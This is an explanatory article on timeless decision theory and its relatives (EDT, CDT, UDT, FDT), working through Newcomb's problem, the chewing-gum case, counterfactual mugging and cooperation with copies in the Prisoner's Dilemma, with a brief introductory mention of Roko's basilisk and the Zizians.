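# Timeless decision theory, acausal cooperation and blackmail, and how fringe readers misapplied them

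## What problems was timeless decision theory built to solve?

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). An agent that follows it chooses as if it were setting the output of the computation it runs, everywhere that computation is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and later writers inferred that such an agent should cooperate with exact copies of itself and refuse some kinds of blackmail. Two later readings of these ideas drew attention well outside philosophy. One is Roko's basilisk, the fear that a future AI might punish people who knew it could exist and did not help create it. The other is a doctrine of never surrendering among people whom outsiders call Zizians, a group that news reports link to six deaths.

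Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, wrote the paper at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Roko's basilisk first appeared on LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 from posts he had written for an older blog, Overcoming Bias, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*.

### Expected utility

Most decision theorists hold that a rational agent maximises expected utility. Utility is a number representing how much the agent wants an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act will lead to it.

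Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying would waste an evening whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study. This is an argument from dominance, in which one act dominates another if it turns out better in every possible state of the world. Her mistake is to ignore that studying changes her chances. Suppose she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she does not. Because studying makes for a dull evening, she values passing at 1 if she studied and 5 if she did not, and failing at −8 if she studied and −2 if she did not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

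So dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states do not depend on the act. Philosophers disagree about what "depend" means here, and the two standard decision theories reflect different answers.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act one would be happiest to learn one had chosen. EDT weights each outcome by its probability given the act, whether or not the act causes the outcome. Under causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects, so a connection between an act and an outcome counts only if the act would bring the outcome about. The two theories agree in the case of a student deciding whether to study, because studying is evidence of passing only because it helps the student pass.

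### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which the theories recommend different choices, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A predictor (an agent that forecasts someone's choice and acts on the forecast before they choose) sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. If the predictor expects you to take only box B, it puts $1,000,000 there. If it expects you to take both, it leaves B empty. It then goes away. You know all this, and you know that its past forecasts were nearly always right.

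| | It predicted one box | It predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right with probability p whichever choice you make, and treat utility as equal to dollars. A follower of EDT calculates that taking one box is worth p × 1,000,000, while taking both is worth (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000, or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. By this calculation, one box is better when p is greater than 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly more accurate than a coin flip. At 99% accuracy, one box is worth $990,000 and both are worth $11,000. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives the general threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million.

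A follower of CDT calculates differently, because the predictor has gone and nothing you do now can change what is in box B. Let q be your probability that the million is there. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000q, and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the decision. Schwarz reinforces the point with an imaginary friend who has seen inside box B and wants you to be as rich as possible. She will advise taking both boxes whether box B is empty or full, so you know her advice without hearing it. It is hard to see why you should act against the advice of someone who shares your aims and knows strictly more than you do, and this seems to be the best argument for two-boxing.

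### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

Newcomb's problem involves an implausibly gifted predictor, and some people decline to draw any lesson from it for that reason. The Prisoner's Dilemma is harder to wave away. Hofstadter, in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983), credits its discovery to Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players in separate rooms each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. With small whole numbers for the payoffs, the game looks like this, your own payoff first:

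| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, you gain 1 by defecting. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 2 each.

Suppose the other player is an exact copy of you, with the same information and habits of thought. Under EDT, you should expect your copy to choose as you do, so you cooperate, because you expect 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Under CDT, it makes no difference that the other player is a copy, since your choice has no influence on theirs. If q is the probability that the copy cooperates, your expected payoff is 2q from cooperating and 2q + 1 from defecting. Both copies therefore defect and get 1 each, as either could have predicted.

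Lewis argued that this is Newcomb's problem in another form. Your copy's choice serves as the prediction of yours, and your reward for the copy's cooperation corresponds to the million in the opaque box. He thought the prediction could come before, during or after the choice, so long as the choice cannot affect it. The copy does not have to be exact. With the payoffs above, defecting gains you 1 and the other's cooperation gains you 2, so r in Lewis's formula is one half, and a follower of EDT cooperates with anyone who is more than 75% likely to choose as it does. Lewis himself would defect no matter how alike the two players were. But he rejected the complaint that such puzzles are too outlandish to matter, because Prisoner's Dilemmas between people who think somewhat alike are "deplorably common in real life".

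Later writers call the connection between the two copies, or between the chooser and the predictor, acausal. It works through prediction, or through two parties running the same reasoning, with no signal or physical influence passing between them. EDT takes account of acausal connections and CDT ignores them. Based on the cases so far, someone who wants to win the million and do well against a copy has reason to prefer EDT.

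### Solomon's Problem

EDT runs into trouble because it also takes account of every other correlation. In the standard example, smoking does not cause cancer, but a hidden lesion or gene causes both cancer and the wish to smoke. Yudkowsky used chewing gum instead, to avoid contradicting what everyone knows about tobacco. He calls this class of problems Solomon's Problem, after a version by Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) about King Solomon.

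In Yudkowsky's version, a study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before age 50, compared with 10% of those who do not. A second study then finds a gene, CGTA, that makes people prone to both abscesses and chewing gum. The second study finds these death rates:

| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

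(The 90% and 10% don't quite fit this table, in which no group of chewers could die at a rate above 89%, but the mismatch doesn't affect the argument.) Gum protects both groups, saving ten in a hundred carriers and three in a hundred non-carriers. But deciding to chew would suggest that you carry the gene, so a follower of EDT abstains. That looks like a plain error, because abstaining gives up some protection without changing the agent's genes. It only avoids creating unwelcome evidence. A follower of CDT chews, which is the answer nearly everyone wants.

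Defenders of EDT have a reply called the tickle defence. If the gene works by making people want gum, an agent can notice the craving (the "tickle") before deciding. The craving is already evidence of the gene, and chewing adds no further evidence, so EDT permits the gum. This is a good reply to the gum case, but Yudkowsky notes that its proponents believe the same reasoning leads an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which gives up the result that made EDT attractive.

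He also built a case, Newcomb's Soda, to which the defence does not obviously apply. You drink one of two sodas, assigned at random, and then choose an ice cream. The chocolate soda gives people an unconscious leaning towards chocolate ice cream, the vanilla soda gives them one towards vanilla, and they cannot detect either by introspection. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. Of earlier subjects who chose chocolate ice cream, 90% had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda. EDT favours chocolate ice cream, because choosing it is a sign that you will receive the million, while CDT favours vanilla.

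Yudkowsky put both this case and Newcomb's problem to four friends who had not met them before. One took both boxes and ate vanilla, as CDT recommends. The other three took one box and ate vanilla, which fits neither theory. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the sample is small, but the combination mattered to him because he thought it was correct. Nozick had suggested that people who answer this way blend the two theories and follow whichever has more money at stake. The soda case counts against that explanation, because the amounts at stake for each theory, a million and a thousand dollars, are the same as in Newcomb's problem.

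### Binding oneself in advance

If it is right to take one box in Newcomb's problem and vanilla ice cream in Newcomb's soda, the predictor and the soda must differ in some relevant way. Gibbard and Harper had said that Newcomb's problem and Solomon's problem have the same structure. Yudkowsky tried to show that they differ by asking what an agent would want to commit to beforehand.

A commitment binds an agent to a later act, whether or not it wants to do it when the time comes. Before the predictor makes its forecast, a follower of CDT would commit to taking only box B, because the commitment would cause the predictor to put in the million. The same agent would refuse to commit to avoiding gum, because no promise about gum will change its genes. So the two problems differ by CDT's own standards. EDT has the opposite fault in the soda case. Before drinking, its follower would commit to choosing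 vanilla ice cream, since the commitment is no evidence about which soda is coming. After drinking, it wants chocolate.

A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem and can rewrite its own decision procedure will switch to one that takes one box. It will do so on purely causal grounds, because keeping CDT leads to $1,000 and switching leads to $1,000,000. Yudkowsky calls a procedure reflectively inconsistent when an agent using it wishes it had a different one. Commitments can fix this, but they may take resources to make, and they don't help an agent that first hears of the boxes after the predictor has left. He wanted TDT to be a procedure whose follower would take one box and chew gum without having committed to it beforehand.

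One way to describe the aim is in terms of policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation that might arise. CDT and EDT, as described so far, compare single acts at the moment of choice, and the act that looks best then may not belong to the policy that does best overall.

### "Why aren't you rich?"

This objection to CDT is old. One-boxers used to tease its followers by asking why they weren't rich if they were so clever, and Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Two-boxers never had the option of taking a million. Gibbard and Harper had already argued that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality, then irrationality will be rewarded. Schwarz compares the problem to air travel, where business-class passengers are richer on average than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket is no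 way to get rich.

The philosopher James Joyce saw nothing inconsistent in a two-boxer who would rather be a one-boxer. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, a two-boxer called Rachel admits that she wishes she were the type who leaves the thousand, as her friend Irene is. Rachel envies Irene's options but does not endorse her choice, which threw away $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a similar position, that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box and irrational to act on it. This seems to us to answer most of the argument from commitment. That argument shows that Newcomb's problem differs from Solomon's, but a defender of CDT can grant the difference and say that the time to exploit it was before the prediction.

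Yudkowsky answers that Newcomb's problem is a fair test of a decision theory. He agrees that a predictor could be designed to reward any procedure. If one paid a million only to people who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, their success would prove nothing. But he argues that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what you will decide, not how you decide it, so everyone who takes one box does equally well, whatever their reason. (Nozick's original predictor was a slight exception, because it also left box B empty for people it expected to toss a coin.) *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which presents the successor to TDT, says that the problem "doesn't punish rational agents; it punishes two-boxers". It adds that calling one-boxing irrational begs the question, since whether it is irrational is the point in dispute.

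A causal theorist can similarly reply that by the time Rachel stands before the boxes, the type of chooser she is has become a fact about her past, which she can no more change than her genes. A test that pays people according to such a fact does not test how they choose. Yudkowsky concedes that no agent can outperform a follower of CDT on problems where the payoff depends only on acts already performed. The two sides disagree about whether the same test should include problems where the payoff also depends on a reliable forecast of the act.

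Lewis called the debate "a standoff" because he thought neither side could argue the other out of its position. He would have liked one-boxers to admit that a predictor could reward choices that were irrational by their standards too. But if a predictor announces a million for whoever makes the choice that EDT condemns, the announcement makes that choice excellent news. EDT then no longer condemns it, so the offer contradicts itself. One-boxers can therefore keep denying that anyone could knowingly get rich by being irrational, while two-boxers can keep saying that this happens in Newcomb's problem every time.

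Philosophers remain split on Newcomb's problem. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question favoured taking two boxes and 31% favoured taking one. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that among the 48 decision theorists in that group, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one.

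## How does timeless decision theory choose an action?

TDT is a modification of CDT. An agent following either theory works out what would happen if it took each option, then picks the one with the best expected result. A CDT agent does this by imagining a change to its physical act, while a TDT agent imagines a change to the output of the computation that produces the act. Yudkowsky made the difference precise with causal diagrams, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about cause and effect.

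### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram consists of variables and arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. In a standard example, the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler runs. Rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The value of each variable depends on the variables that point to it and on background factors of its own.

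Seeing that the sidewalk is wet should make you think rain more likely, but pouring water on it yourself should not. To represent pouring the water, you set the sidewalk variable to "wet" and delete the arrows leading into it, because rain and the sprinkler no longer determine its value. Then you recompute everything downstream. The sidewalk becomes more slippery, while the probabilities of rain, the sprinkler and the season stay the same. Setting a variable this way is called an intervention, which Pearl writes as do(X = x).

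With this notation, EDT and CDT differ only in how they assign probabilities to outcomes:

- EDT: choose the act A that maximises the sum over outcomes O of U(O) × P(O | A)
- CDT: choose the act A that maximises the sum over outcomes O of U(O) × P(O | do(A))

In Newcomb's problem, your state of mind early in the morning affects both the predictor's forecast and your later act, and the forecast determines what is in box B. A follower of CDT who considers taking one box sets the act variable to that choice and deletes the arrow into it from the earlier state of mind. The probability that box B is full is then the same for either act, so they take both boxes.

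Yudkowsky objects that causal theorists don't reason like this about anyone else. He imagines Bob, a causal theorist who has watched the predictor play a thousand games. When Bob sees another player take only box B, he correctly expects the box to hold a million dollars. But when Bob makes his own choice, he deletes an arrow from the causal diagram that he relied on when reasoning about the other players.

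Treating one's own act as a special case can also cost money. Suppose box B was full in 63 of the last 100 games, and a follower of CDT who has not yet worked out what they will do takes 63% as the chance that it is full now. They can press a third button, which takes both boxes and bets $100 that box B is full, returning $500 if it is. At 63%, the bet appears to gain $215 on average. But the predictor leaves the box empty for people who take both, so they lose the $100. They can avoid this loss by predicting their own choice first, but then they need that prediction before they can choose sensibly.

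A causal theorist can answer that the fair test of an act is to have an outside force, unknown to the predictor, press the button for you. If it pressed "only box B" for someone the predictor expected to take both, that person would get nothing, as CDT implies. Yudkowsky concedes that no experiment can settle the dispute. All three theories can correctly predict the result of the act an agent performs, but they disagree about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

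### A node for a computation

Yudkowsky uses an example with two calculators to show what ordinary causal diagrams leave out. One is in Mongolia and the other is on Neptune, and both are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected both down to the transistors, but you haven't worked out the answer yourself. Someone trustworthy tells you that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you think each is equally likely.

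In an ordinary causal diagram, two events that do not affect each other can be correlated only through a common cause. Once you know everything relevant about that cause, the correlation should disappear. Since you know the full state of both machines, the diagram implies that their displays are independent, with a 25% chance that the machine in Mongolia shows 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168. A bet paying $100 on that combination would then be worth $25, but nobody sensible would pay even ten cents for it, because both machines are computing the same product.

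Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each display. Nobody can observe this node directly, but anyone who sees one display can infer the product, and from it the other display, without any signal travelling between the planets. The displays are logically dependent because both depend on the output of the same computation, though neither causes the other. The node represents uncertainty about arithmetic, not a physical cause, but he gives it arrows because this uncertainty behaves in the diagram much like uncertainty about a physical cause.

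A computation here is an algorithm together with its input. For example, multiplication is an algorithm whose answer depends on its input, while 678 × 987 is a computation with exactly one answer.

The next step is to treat the agent's own decision as the output of a computation. In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, the chooser is Andy, whose mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings and runs the copy through the whole experiment. It puts the million in box B if the copy takes one box. The real Andy chooses at 8 a.m. The important part of the diagram looks like this:

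- Output of Andy's computation → simulated Andy's choice → contents of box B
- Output of Andy's computation → real Andy's choice

### The rule

Yudkowsky's post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) gives the rule in symbols. Choose the act A that maximises

sum over outcomes O of U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

U(O) is the utility of an outcome O. The symbol □→ means "if the first statement were true, the second would be true". To evaluate this, the agent intervenes on the node for its own output, setting it to A, then recomputes everything downstream and calculates the probability of each outcome. It does this for every available act and outputs the one with the highest expected utility. TDT differs from CDT only in where the agent intervenes.

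"This computation" refers to the calculation that is comparing the acts. Despite the apparent circularity, an agent can have a node for its own output before knowing its value, just as you can have a node for 678 × 987 before multiplying. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves, so the calculation need not call itself forever.

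"Rest of universe", after the vertical bar, stands for what the agent takes as given, including the starting state of its own decision process. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* says that factors such as upbringing and education determine who is deciding, but the decision is still up to that person. The 2010 paper describes the procedure in words but postpones the full formal algorithm because Yudkowsky wanted to add more steps.

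### Newcomb's problem step by step

In his model, Andy first sets the output of his computation to "take only box B". The simulated Andy takes one box, so the predictor fills box B. The real Andy also takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Next he sets the output to "take both". The simulated Andy takes both, the predictor leaves box B empty, and the real Andy gets $1,000. The first output earns more, so his computation returns it in both the simulation and the real Andy.

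If the predictor is only 99% accurate, the arrow from Andy's computation to the forecast represents a probabilistic link instead of a certain one. Yudkowsky and Soares work through this case for their successor theory and find that each option has the same value as it does under EDT, though the reasoning is different.

An agent that follows this reasoning becomes almost certain that it will take one box, and so almost certain that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this confidence gives it no reason to take both boxes, because it must still compare the options by changing the output of its computation. When it imagines taking both boxes, it also imagines a different forecast and an empty box B. Its confidence that the box is full depends on the computation returning "one box", so it cannot keep that confidence while imagining the other answer.

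### Solomon's Problem step by step

In the chewing-gum case, Yudkowsky first asks how the correlation between chewing and the dangerous gene could survive once people had read the research. If everyone followed CDT, they would all start chewing, and chewing would no longer indicate the gene. He therefore supposes that people without the gene run one decision computation, E, which follows EDT without the tickle defence and returns "avoid gum". People with the gene run another, X, which returns "chew gum".

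In his diagram, the gene affects a person's risk of abscesses and which of the two computations they run, but not what either computation returns. Similarly, a manufacturer can choose which sum to wire into a calculator but can't change that sum's answer.

Now suppose you don't know whether you carry the gene, and let g be the probability that you do. No arrow leads from the output of your computation to the gene, so g stays the same whichever output you consider. With the death rates from the second study, the calculation is:

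- Chew: risk of death = 0.89g + 0.08(1 − g)
- Avoid: risk of death = 0.99g + 0.11(1 − g)

Avoiding gum raises the risk by 0.03 + 0.07g, which is positive for every possible g. If g is one half, the risk is 48.5% for people who chew and 55% for people who avoid gum. TDT therefore recommends chewing, as CDT does.

Yudkowsky also uses the diagram to explain where EDT goes wrong. Someone who thinks "if I avoided gum, I would probably not have the gene" imagines changing their own decision while everyone else who runs the same computation keeps chewing. But if the computation returned "avoid", everyone running it would avoid gum, and avoiding it would no longer be evidence of lacking the gene.

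The three theories compare as follows:

| | What the agent does in imagination | Does the chance that box B is full change? | Does the chance of having the gene change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Learns that it has performed the act | Yes | Yes |
| CDT | Sets the act | No | No |
| TDT | Sets the output of its computation | Yes | No |

So TDT gives both answers Yudkowsky wanted without requiring the agent to commit beforehand. It does so because one diagram has an arrow from the computation to the forecast, while the other has no arrow from the computation to the gene. Anyone who would draw the arrows differently can therefore dispute the advice.

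### Updateless decision theory and the counterfactual mugging

The rule does not settle how an agent should treat something it has just observed. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case where this matters. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 after tails. You had not heard of the offer before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again.

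Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, while being someone who refuses is worth nothing. After the coin lands tails, paying only loses you $100, so followers of CDT and EDT refuse.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends paying. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a program, S, that receives all its memories and sensory data as an input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs S, perhaps in several places. S considers each output it could return on its present input, estimates how the whole world program would run, and picks the output with the best expected result. S does not change the probabilities of the possible worlds in light of the input.

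In the mugging, the world program has two equally likely branches. In one, Omega asks S for $100, and in the other, Omega works out what S would have done if asked. The output S returns when given "tails" affects both branches, so S pays.

Dai shows that such an agent can still learn. In his example, an agent watches balls being drawn one at a time from an urn that starts with five red and five white. Before each draw, it gives a probability that the ball will be red, and it is scored for accuracy. After any sequence of draws, its best answer is the share of red balls among those left, which is what ordinary updating gives. Worlds with different draws do not affect this answer, because the agent's output for its present input makes no difference in them.

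People usually say that a follower of TDT updates on what it observes and a follower of UDT does not. If "rest of universe" in the TDT rule includes the fact that the coin landed tails, the heads branch has no weight and a follower of TDT keeps the $100. But LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes TDT's answer as apparently undefined, and Parfit's hitchhiker, which *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists among the problems that TDT solves, gives some reason for caution. In Yudkowsky's version, you are dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at reading faces will take you to town only if you are really going to pay $100 on arrival. Once you are in town, you gain nothing more by paying. If a follower of TDT pays anyway, it cannot be taking everything it has seen as given. Yudkowsky acknowledged that TDT had open problems, and wrote that Nesov and Dai may have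 solved one of them with UDT.

Readers of Nesov's post disagreed about whether paying is rational. One argument for paying is that if the coin had landed heads and Omega told you that you had missed $10,000 because you would have refused to pay on tails, you would wish you were someone who pays. The only way to be that kind of person is to pay when the coin lands tails. The obvious reply is that the coin did land tails, so you would be giving up real money for a benefit in a situation that did not occur.

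Another reader invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you had a probability p of meeting No-mega and 1 − p of meeting Omega, being someone who pays would be better when 4,950(1 − p) is greater than 10,000p, or when p is below about 33%. The example shows how much UDT's choice depends on the probabilities an agent started with, though it doesn't refute UDT. One commenter asked why anyone should decide by an old probability when they have a better one. A defender of UDT has to answer that the aim is to have the best policy across all the situations an agent might have faced, including those it now knows did not happen. People who don't share that aim have little reason to pay Omega.

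### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) restates TDT in terms of mathematical functions, treating an agent's decision procedure as a function that takes beliefs and observations as inputs and returns an act. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. Subjunctive dependence is broader than logical dependence because it includes ordinary causation. If a scribe copies down what a calculator displays, the writing depends on the calculation. If two calculators both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, because changing one would leave the other pink.

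Their rule is to choose the act a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the utility of the outcome and E is its expected value. P is the agent's probabilities, G is a diagram of what depends on what, and x is what the agent has observed. CDT's matching rule uses do(act = a) and then conditions on x. FDT differs in two ways. The agent intervenes on its function's output instead of its body's movement, and it treats the observation as an input to the function instead of a fact that rules out other possibilities. In the counterfactual mugging, FDT's rule leaves the probability of heads at one half, so a follower of FDT pays, as a follower of UDT does.

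Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single act. They think the choice between versions matters only in some problems with several agents, so they use the simpler one for most of their argument.

The theory has met resistance in academic philosophy. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes refereeing the article for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, but the article had already been revised once and still had serious problems, so the editors rejected it. He also thinks the account is wrong.

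### What would be true if a computation had a different output?

An agent using any of these theories has to work out what would happen if its computation returned each possible answer. But the computation is deterministic, so it can return only one. Any other answer is logically impossible, like 6,288 + 1,048 not being 7,336. Standard logic doesn't help, because anything follows from a contradiction. The agent needs a way to decide which other facts would change along with the output, and there is no agreed account of how to do this. This problem is often called the problem of logical counterfactuals.

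Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They would like an operation that takes a false mathematical statement and returns the probabilities an agent should have if it were true. They do not know how to define one, so they require someone to supply the diagram G, which already shows how changing the output would affect everything else. CDT also needs a diagram, but Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody has done the same for logical structure, and they are not sure that it can be done satisfactorily within Pearl's framework. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory. Dai leaves a similar gap in UDT, where a "mathematical intuition subroutine" supplies the agent's beliefs about what its output would affect.

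The gap matters little in Newcomb's problem, because the person posing the problem specifies what depends on what. It matters far more when someone applies the theory to real events, because they must draw the diagram themselves and the theory has no method for checking it.

Yudkowsky replies that an agent does not know which of the imagined outputs are impossible until it has finished deciding. He thinks CDT is worse in this respect, because a causal theorist can know that the simulated Andy and the real Andy run the same computation and still imagine them giving different answers, which is an obvious contradiction. This is a reasonable defence of considering each output, but it doesn't show what else would change if the output were different.

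Yudkowsky and Soares add that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved and unrefuted conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its denial must be impossible. An agent's question is also narrower, since it only has to ask how, for example, a predictor's forecast would change. People often manage to do this, which is evidence that workable methods exist, but it does not show what those methods are or who is right when two people disagree.

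They also argue that in a deterministic world an agent's body can perform only one act, so a follower of CDT who considers other acts is imagining impossible things too. This seems a good answer to the complaint that followers of FDT believe they can control mathematics. It is less effective against the complaint about missing diagrams, because CDT can use Pearl's methods to find causal diagrams.

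Yudkowsky and Soares considered avoiding the problem by asking "what if I used a different decision function?" instead of "what if my function returned something else?", but rejected the idea because the predictor forecasts the function the agent really has. To get the right answer in Newcomb's problem, the agent would still have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if that function behaved differently, which brings back the original question.

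### When do two processes run the same computation?

The other gap concerns which events depend on an agent's computation. An exact copy of the agent is the easy case, and Yudkowsky tries to extend it to processes that reach the same result by different steps. Carl Friedrich Gauss, for example, is said to have seen as a schoolboy that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without adding them one by one. Yudkowsky treats two computations as a single node if they provably always give the same answer. A predictor could therefore forecast Andy with a much simpler model of him, as long as the simplification never changes the result.

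Most real predictions would not come with a proof. Suppose the real Andy sits in a room with green walls and the predictor simulates him in rooms of every other colour. In 999 simulations out of 1,000, he takes one box. The inputs differ, so these are strictly different computations, but the colour of the walls hardly affects his reasoning. Yudkowsky would draw an arrow from Andy's computation to the forecast and attach a probability to it. He calls this "somewhat ad-hoc", because these diagrams were not designed to represent uncertainty about related mathematical facts. He believes this does not affect which action TDT selects when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, but that leaves open the cases where one person's choice predicts another's only moderately well.

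He goes further with two people, Mary and Norman. Mary asks whether chewing gum would be best for Mary, and Norman asks whether it would be best for Norman. If each says "I" instead, they are asking the same question, and so in a sense running the same computation "on the appropriate level of abstraction". But he gives no general rule for finding that level. A detailed enough description would make every person's computation different, while a loose enough one would make it the same for everyone who tries to get what they want. The level you choose affects how many other people's decisions you should treat as changing with yours, and therefore whether you should cooperate with someone who is only roughly like you.

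The same difficulty affects Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor does not model your reasoning, but tests your blood for a gene that is common among people who take one box. It could still be right 99% of the time. The forecast would then depend on the gene and not on your computation, as in Solomon's Problem, so TDT would recommend taking both boxes. TDT can therefore recommend opposite choices for two predictors with the same record, and a player who knew only the record could not tell which choice to make. Followers of CDT do not have this problem because they take both boxes whatever the record is, and neither do followers of EDT, who can decide from the record alone.

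Yudkowsky and Soares assume, for the sake of argument, that an agent can somehow identify all and only the things that depend on its decision procedure, and ask what it should do then. This is a fair way to define a theory, but in practice identifying those things would be most of the agent's work. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* had listed the missing parts in 2009, including how to handle computations that depend on other computations, are uncertainly correlated with them, or reason about them without simulating them exactly.

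### Related work in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a general measure for comparing decision theories, to replace arguments about individual puzzles. Sjölander (2026) proposes one in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. It measures how well a theory would perform if a whole population were made to follow it, for example through education. He also introduces "personal decision theory", under which agents choose the act that would give them the most utility according to their own subjective model, and shows that it is optimal by this measure under certain assumptions. His framework clarifies the older dispute between EDT and CDT by defining both with the structural equations that statisticians use to study causation.

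*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a learning agent that compares whole policies and, when it is unsure which environment it is in, scores each policy by the worst case. The agent's model of the environment can take the policy itself as an input, which covers problems like Newcomb's, where the environment responds to what kind of agent it contains. This resembles UDT's approach, and it avoids the question of what would be true if a computation had a different output, because the model already specifies what happens under each policy.

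*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes an approach closer to EDT. Its agents are part of the universe they try to predict, and they treat their own actions as evidence about which universe they are in, as well as causes of what happens next. This evidence can include mere correlations, which TDT was meant to exclude. Such an agent must remain somewhat uncertain about what it will do, because otherwise the value of some policies would be undefined. Yudkowsky relies on a similar uncertainty when he says that an agent can consider other outputs only while it does not yet know its own.

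## When does it recommend cooperating, and with whom?

TDT recommends cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when the other player's choice depends closely enough on the output of your own computation. Even a follower of TDT who cares only about its own score cooperates in that case, because it expects to score higher by doing so. It defects against anyone who would make the same choice whatever it did. Yudkowsky claims only that TDT can produce mutual cooperation "under certain circumstances".

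### An exact copy

If you play the game from the first section against an exact copy of yourself with the same information, the diagram has one node for the output of your shared computation, with an arrow to each player's choice. Setting the node to "cooperate" makes both of you cooperate and earns you 2, while setting it to "defect" makes both of you defect and earns you 1, so TDT recommends cooperating. The payoffs of 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator don't affect the calculation, because no output of the shared computation leads to them.

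An agent can't cheat its copy by settling on cooperation and then switching at the last moment. The switch would be part of the computation, so the copy would switch too.

The two players' information has to match only where it affects the decision, as with the coloured walls in Newcomb's problem. A copy that has just read a note saying you have already chosen may choose differently from you, because the note could prompt reasoning that you never go through.

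### A player who is only similar

Few players are exact copies. Let s be the chance that the other player runs your computation, and suppose that if they don't, they cooperate with some probability q whatever you do. Your expected payoffs are then:

- Cooperate: 2s + 2q(1 − s)
- Defect: s + (1 + 2q)(1 − s)

In the second line, a defector facing an independent player gets 3 with probability q and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 2q. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 2s − 1, so cooperating is better only if s is greater than 1/2. q drops out because defecting against an independent player gets you exactly 1 more than cooperating, whether they cooperate or defect. At s = 0.6, cooperating is worth 0.2 more than defecting, and at s = 0.4 it is worth 0.2 less.

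*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold from a more general theory that also covers games with several players. In a two-player game like this one, the threshold is what you give up by cooperating divided by what the other player's cooperation is worth to you. If their cooperation were worth 5 points instead of 2, the threshold would fall to 20%, and at 10 points to 10%. Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the threshold.

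Lewis's formula in the first section gave a different figure for this game, a 75% chance that the other player chooses as you do. The two figures are consistent because s doesn't count matches that happen by chance. If s is one half and an independent player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, half of the remaining cases also match, which brings the total to 75%.

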